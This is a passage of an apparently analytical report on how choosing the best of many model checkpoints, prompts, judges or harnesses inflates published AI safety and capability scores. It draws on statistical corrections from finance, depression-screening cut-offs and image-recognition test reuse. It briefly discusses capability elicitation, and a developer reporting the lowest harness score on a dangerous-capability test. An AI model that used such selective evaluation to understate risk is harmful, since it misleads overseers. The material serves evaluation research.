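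Publishing scores for both conditions avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic did so in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which lists separate harmless response rates for the bare model and the consumer site.

Outside testers can remove some of the developer's choices. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. When outsiders write their own prompts and pick their own judge, the developer can't choose those to suit the model. The developer may still decide which checkpoint to send them and which of many results to feature at launch. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's benchmark graphs for GPT-6.2 "somewhat selected". A correction for the configurations tried within one test would not account for the choice of which tests to feature.

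### What reporting rules would reveal

Kosch asks researchers to document their prompts transparently. If researchers publish at least the final prompt, other people can try similar wordings and see how much the score changes, but they still won't know how many wordings the researchers rejected.

Singh and colleagues propose a ban on retracting scores, which would reveal more. Readers would know how many versions a developer submitted and how each one scored, which is nearly enough to estimate search optimism when the errors are independent. The developer could still compare 200 checkpoints privately before submitting any, but that choice would not inflate the leaderboard rating through luck, because it would depend on other test items rather than users' votes.

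Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmark operators test each model with several prompts, or report how sensitive its score is to the prompt next to the main score. The operators would then produce something like a specification curve for every model.

The log of changes that the NAAIMES guidance recommends comes closest to what a correction needs, but that guidance doesn't cover refusal tests.

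### When evaluators want the highest score

Safety reports also cover tests of what harm a model could help someone cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability. A high score on such a test indicates greater risk, and the most serious mistake is to miss an ability that an attacker would later find. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and harnesses and report the best result, a practice called capability elicitation.

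Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much an evaluator can underestimate a model by using only one setup, although the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower with the Standard harness than with the adapted setup. For GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the gap was 80 points. Search optimism is much smaller, at less than 5 points for the best of 20 equally good setups on 400 tasks.

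The highest score still overstates, on average, the true score of the setup that produced it. But the evaluator wants to know how much anyone could get out of the model, and attackers may find setups the evaluator never tried. Subtracting this search optimism would lower the estimate and make it less cautious.

An evaluator who reports the best refusal score needs a lower confidence limit that allows for every candidate, but one testing for danger needs an upper limit on the best setup's true score, which doesn't have to allow for the number of setups if the list was fixed in advance. For the setup with the highest true score, the measured score plus 1.64 standard errors is at or above the true score about 95% of the time. The highest such limit on the list can't be lower than that setup's limit, so it covers the best true score at least as often. If the top setup solves 30% of 400 tasks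 and the others have lower limits, the upper limit is about 33.8%, whether the list contained 20 setups or 200. This limit doesn't cover setups outside the list.

A correction for search optimism is still appropriate for some questions about capability, such as how the chosen setup will perform on new tasks, or whether one model is more capable than another when the evaluator searched much harder with the first.

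The direction of the correction depends on which result the evaluator favoured. A developer might prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a high one could require expensive safeguards. If it tried several harnesses and reported the lowest score, the covariances in the formula for search optimism would be negative, and the correction would have to raise the score. Correcting for luck would still leave the larger error from using a weak harness. OpenAI had reason to investigate the harness behind its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because it wanted a higher score. A similarly low score on a test of biological capability would have reassured the developer, leaving it with less reason to check the settings.

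## What happened in fields where trials went uncounted

Investors, doctors and image-recognition researchers have relied on results that someone picked as the best of many, often without a record of the rest. Some later measured how much this selection had inflated the results, or tried to correct for it, and their experience gives a rough idea of what a safety evaluator could achieve.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

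Analysts usually test an investment strategy with a backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. They often summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A computer can run millions of backtests, and the best of them will look profitable even if none of the strategies tested works.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. It starts with a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent strategies would reach on average if none of them had any skill:

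SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. The bracket approximates the expected largest of N standard normal draws. For 20 draws it gives 1.90, and the exact value is 1.87.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the estimated probability that the chosen strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the hurdle:

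DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, g₃ measures how lopsided they are, and g₄ measures how often they take extreme values. An analyst needs a result above 0.95 to reject luck as the explanation at the 5% level.

Four of the six inputs come from the chosen strategy's own returns. The other two, N and V, describe the search. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, point out that nobody can estimate N and V from the selected strategy, and that researchers commonly hide, underreport or fail to track them, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud.

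Even with both numbers, the formula doesn't fit a safety score very well. It tests whether a strategy has any skill, and a safety score has no natural equivalent of zero skill. V also includes any real differences between the strategies, so it measures pure luck only if they are equally good. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints whose true scores vary as much as their errors, the hurdle would be about 4.0 points above the average score, although the search optimism is only 2.0 points.

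### Filling in the missing inputs

Recent trading papers show how authors deal with N and V in practice. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials in its ledger by the time it evaluated its preregistered strategies on 139 days of returns. Most of the other trials had produced measures other than Sharpe ratios, so the paper could not calculate a variance across them and instead took V from a theoretical formula for the chance error in a single Sharpe ratio. This set the hurdle at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, expects true values not much above 2.5 per year, so no realistic strategy could have passed on so few days of data.

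The ledger later grew to 1,620 trials. With the same 139 days, the thousand extra trials would raise the formula's hurdle by only about a tenth, to about 0.29.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates V from the seven variants of a selling rule that could still be rerun, and calls this an approximation because the documented trials also varied other parts of the strategy. An evaluator who had saved scores for seven judge wordings but had also changed the prompt template would have the same problem, because the seven saved scores might vary much less than the full set did.

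### Counting correlated trials

A complete ledger still doesn't give N, because the formula assumes independent trials and most strategies resemble one another. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) notes that independence is hard to determine. López de Prado and Lewis estimate N by grouping similar strategies:

1. Calculate the correlation between the returns of every pair of strategies, and convert it into a distance, so that highly correlated strategies are close together.
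2. Divide the strategies into two groups, then three, and so on, with a standard clustering method.
3. Keep the division whose groups are most clearly separated, and try again to divide the groups that are less distinct than average.
4. Merge the strategies in each group into one. The number of groups replaces N, and the variance of the merged strategies' Sharpe ratios replaces V.

They tested this on artificial data with 20 to 160 strategies in a known number of groups, and it frequently found the correct number.

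The adjustment can be large. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups. The chosen strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, the hurdle was 0.11, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. With the same variance V and 2,304 independent trials, the hurdle would have been about 0.25 and the deflated ratio about 0.02. This strategy fails either way, but a better one could pass or fail depending on how the trials were grouped.

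The number of groups also differs from the effective number of candidates as defined here, because an evaluator can still pick the luckiest candidate within a group. Suppose 2,304 equally good candidates form nine groups of 256, with an error correlation of 0.8 within each group and none between groups. The best score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Roughly 140 independent candidates would produce the same error, whereas nine would produce an error of 1.5 standard errors. Merging each group into one strategy leaves this within-group luck out of the calculation.

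Clustering requires the full series of returns for every strategy, which is the equivalent of a score table. Evaluators can't cluster the candidates without that table, and if they have it, they can resample it directly and don't need an effective number.

### Subtracting luck or shrinking toward the average

Pav studied how to estimate the chosen strategy's true Sharpe ratio, which is closer to what a reader of a safety score wants. One method subtracts the expected luck of the best of k equally good, independent strategies. Another, the James–Stein estimator, pulls the best result toward the average of all k results:

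estimate = average + (1 − (k − 2)s²/D) × (best − average)

Here s is the standard error of one result, and D is the sum of squared distances between the results and their average. If the fraction is greater than one, the estimate is the average. The more the results vary beyond what chance would produce, the less the method shrinks the best result.

Suppose the scores of 20 checkpoints average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a maximum of 94%. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Subtracting the expected luck from the best score gives 91.2%, which is too low on average if the true scores follow a bell curve. The James–Stein estimate is 92.1%. An evaluator could correct the best score this way without the full score table, using only the number of candidates, their average, their spread and the standard error.

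Pav also simulated many analysts who had each picked the best of a different number of strategies, then checked how well each estimate ranked the chosen strategies by true performance. With independent returns, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.76 for James–Stein, 0.62 for subtraction and 0.21 for the uncorrected best result. Comparing safety scores from developers who tried different numbers of test configurations is a similar task.

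The order reversed when the strategies' returns had correlations between 0.75 and 0.9. The uncorrected result did best, at 0.46, and James–Stein fell to 0.32. High correlation leaves little luck to remove, but Pav's versions of the corrections don't account for it and subtract too much. In the checkpoint example, a correlation of 0.8 leaves only 0.67 points of error specific to each checkpoint. Using that figure for s raises the James–Stein estimate from 92.1% to 93.6%.

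Pav's simulations don't show which correction is best for every leaderboard. The James–Stein estimator left some upward bias when the true values didn't follow a bell curve, and Xu and colleagues found that a related method removed little of the bias on SWE-bench Verified.

### Estimating tests that nobody published

Harvey, Liu and Zhu tried to correct a whole field's results for unrecorded trials. They collected about 300 published "factors", such as company size, that seem to explain or predict stock returns. Each came with a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Journals usually require a t-statistic of at least 1.96, so most failed attempts are missing from the collection.

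*Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (Chen, 2018) explains that their method has to assume that false factors have no effect and that the expected t-statistics of true factors follow an exponential distribution, in which small effects are more common than large ones. It also has to assume that researchers can see every result with a t-statistic above 2.57, but only half of those between 1.96 and 2.57. Fitting this model to the published results yields an estimate that 44% of all the factors tried were false. The fitted model then supplies the missing results below 1.96.

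*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) simulated this model and found that it takes roughly 1,170 attempts to produce 300 factors above 1.96. But that number depends heavily on the share of false factors, because about 42% of true factors and 5% of false ones exceed 1.96 in the model. Producing 300 such factors would take about 710 attempts if none of the factors tried were false, and about 1,730 if two thirds were.

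Chen shows that the published results are little help in telling these cases apart. Few false factors have large t-statistics, so changing the share of false factors from zero to two thirds barely alters the distribution above 2.57. The cases differ mainly in the number of small t-statistics, which nobody published. Chen also refitted a similar model to resampled data on 183 published predictors to estimate the t-statistic journals should require to keep false findings at 5%. The 90% interval ran from 0 to 3.0, so we can't tell from these data whether the usual 1.96 is too low or too high.

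The average inflation of the published results is much easier to estimate. Chen found that it was at most 28%, and that at most 22% of the published predictors were false, both with 95% confidence. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated the inflation at 12% across 156 portfolios. Their estimate is this small because returns differed between predictors by more than luck could explain. A t-statistic of 4, about the average in Harvey, Liu and Zhu's data, is roughly 280 times as likely to come from a true factor as from a false one, so the number of failed attempts matters little for results that strong.

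Researchers also disagree about what the higher hurdles show. Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) replies that this conclusion mistakes "insignificant" for "false". In the simulation in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, 81% of the factors that passed the usual hurdle of 1.96 but missed a raised one were true.

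This approach is a poor fit for safety scores because it requires a large set of published results with standard errors and a fairly clear rule for what gets published. It also works best for large effects. A safety improvement of 3 points with a standard error of 1.5 has a t-statistic of only 2. In the exponential model, a false factor produces a value near 2 slightly more than half as often as a true one, so the conclusion depends heavily on the unknown share of failures.

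An average failure rate can also be the wrong measure. López de Prado and Lewis argue that investors usually see only the best strategy, so the failure rate across a whole family of strategies is of little use to them. Someone deciding whether to deploy one model is in the same position.

### Cut-offs for medical tests

A depression questionnaire, like a safety classifier, uses a cut-off to turn a rating into a yes-or-no label. Researchers often choose the cut-off that works best for their patients, then report its sensitivity (the share of depressed people it flags) and specificity (the share of other people it doesn't flag) for the same patients. Leeflang and colleagues warned in 2008 that this biases these figures, and *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* cites them for the point that the bias is a particular problem in small samples.

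*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the inflation for the PHQ-9, a nine-question test with a total score from 0 to 27. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from a large pooled database of real participants, found the best cut-off in each sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the full database.

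| Participants | Sensitivity too high by (points, 95% interval) | Specificity too high by (points) | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 (4.3 to 5.5) | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 (1.8 to 2.6) | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The inflation in sensitivity is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts. Scaling the 6.4 points at 100 participants by that rule gives 4.5, 2.9 and 2.0 points for the larger samples.

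Sensitivity is inflated more than specificity, probably because depressed participants are a minority. If 10 of 100 participants are depressed and the true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the standard error is 12.6 points for sensitivity and 4.2 for specificity. A safety classifier has the same problem when harmful answers are rare, so a developer should look at the number of harmful examples rather than the total. With ten harmful examples, the theoretical limit on inflation from choosing a lucky threshold is about 20 points, and the inflation measured here is well below that.

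The separate sensitivity and specificity columns mix luck with real changes. A lower cut-off catches more depressed people but also flags more healthy ones, so when a sample's best cut-off is 6, true sensitivity is higher than at 8 and true specificity is lower. The sum of the two is easier to interpret. If 8 has the highest sum in the full database, no other cut-off can truly do better, so the 7.0-point excess at 100 participants comes entirely from luck.

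Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020) note in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* that when the best cut-off in a small study differs from the standard one, researchers sometimes argue that their patients are unusual and need a different cut-off. The explanation may be right, but chance alone would also produce different cut-offs in different samples. Similarly, a developer who moves a threshold after seeing the results can easily find a reason why the model needed a different one.

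Unlike the trading papers, these studies can be checked without a record of what the researchers tried. The questionnaire has only 28 possible totals, so anyone with the data can list every cut-off and repeat the choice. The same is true of a safety classifier if its ratings are saved and only the threshold changed, but not if the developer also rewrote the judge's instructions, because that changes the ratings.

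### Test sets that everyone reuses

For years, image recognition researchers chose models by their scores on the same public test sets, and nobody could count how many models they had tried. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most popular collections, closely following the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell significantly on the new sets, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order.

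The newest models lost less than older ones, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If years of selection had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had had more time to adapt them to the old images. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from a systematic difference between the two sets of images. Similarly, when a safety evaluator writes new requests, the score can fall because they are harder, even if there was no search optimism in the old score.

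A larger test set also reduces the inflation from picking the best score. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 0.19 points, and picking the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would inflate the score by about 0.6 points. With 400 images, it would inflate the score by about 7 points.

Another reason is that the models make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues found that image classifiers of the time were highly similar, and showed in theory and in experiments that this makes a test set last longer. Two models that are 85% similar can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy, so similarity leaves room for progress.

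An evaluator can measure this similarity with just two sets of labels. If two configurations have the same true safe rate p and disagree on a share d of the answers, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

Suppose two judge wordings each label 95% of 400 answers safe and disagree on eight of them. Then the disagreement rate d is 2%, the correlation ρ is about 0.79, and picking the better wording inflates the score by about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.61 if the errors were independent.

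Mania and colleagues left open whether other kinds of models are as similar. In the held-out tests of language models described earlier, the top score was barely inflated on a benchmark with a clear leader, but badly inflated on a 50-task test and in loops that kept reusing 16 items. The reassuring ImageNet result therefore doesn't hold for small tests that a developer uses many times.

Those experiments held back items from the same source. Writing new questions for a public benchmark also tests for memorisation, because a language model may have seen the old questions during training. A lower score on the new questions could come from having memorised the old answers rather than from choosing among configurations, and a correction for search optimism would not account for the effect of memorisation.

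### When the missing count mattered

Once a search is large, its exact size has little effect on the correction. If the candidates are equally good and independent, going from 710 to 1,730 of them raises the amount by which chance is expected to inflate the best score from about 3.2 to 3.4 standard errors. Going from two to ten raises it from 0.56 to 1.54. An informal search by one evaluator is probably closer to this smaller range, where a few forgotten attempts can easily double the correction.

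Software can sometimes record every trial. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), an AI system proposes trading strategies, and each one must go through a single evaluation program that records it. A safety team could also run all its tests through one program. The record would still omit anything the team tried elsewhere, including earlier versions of the program, and the configurations it would have tried if the results had been different.

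When the history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) gives results and intervals that apply only to the strategies in the study, without estimating the missing inputs. A developer without a log could do the same by publishing the uncorrected safety score and saying that it came from a search of unknown size.
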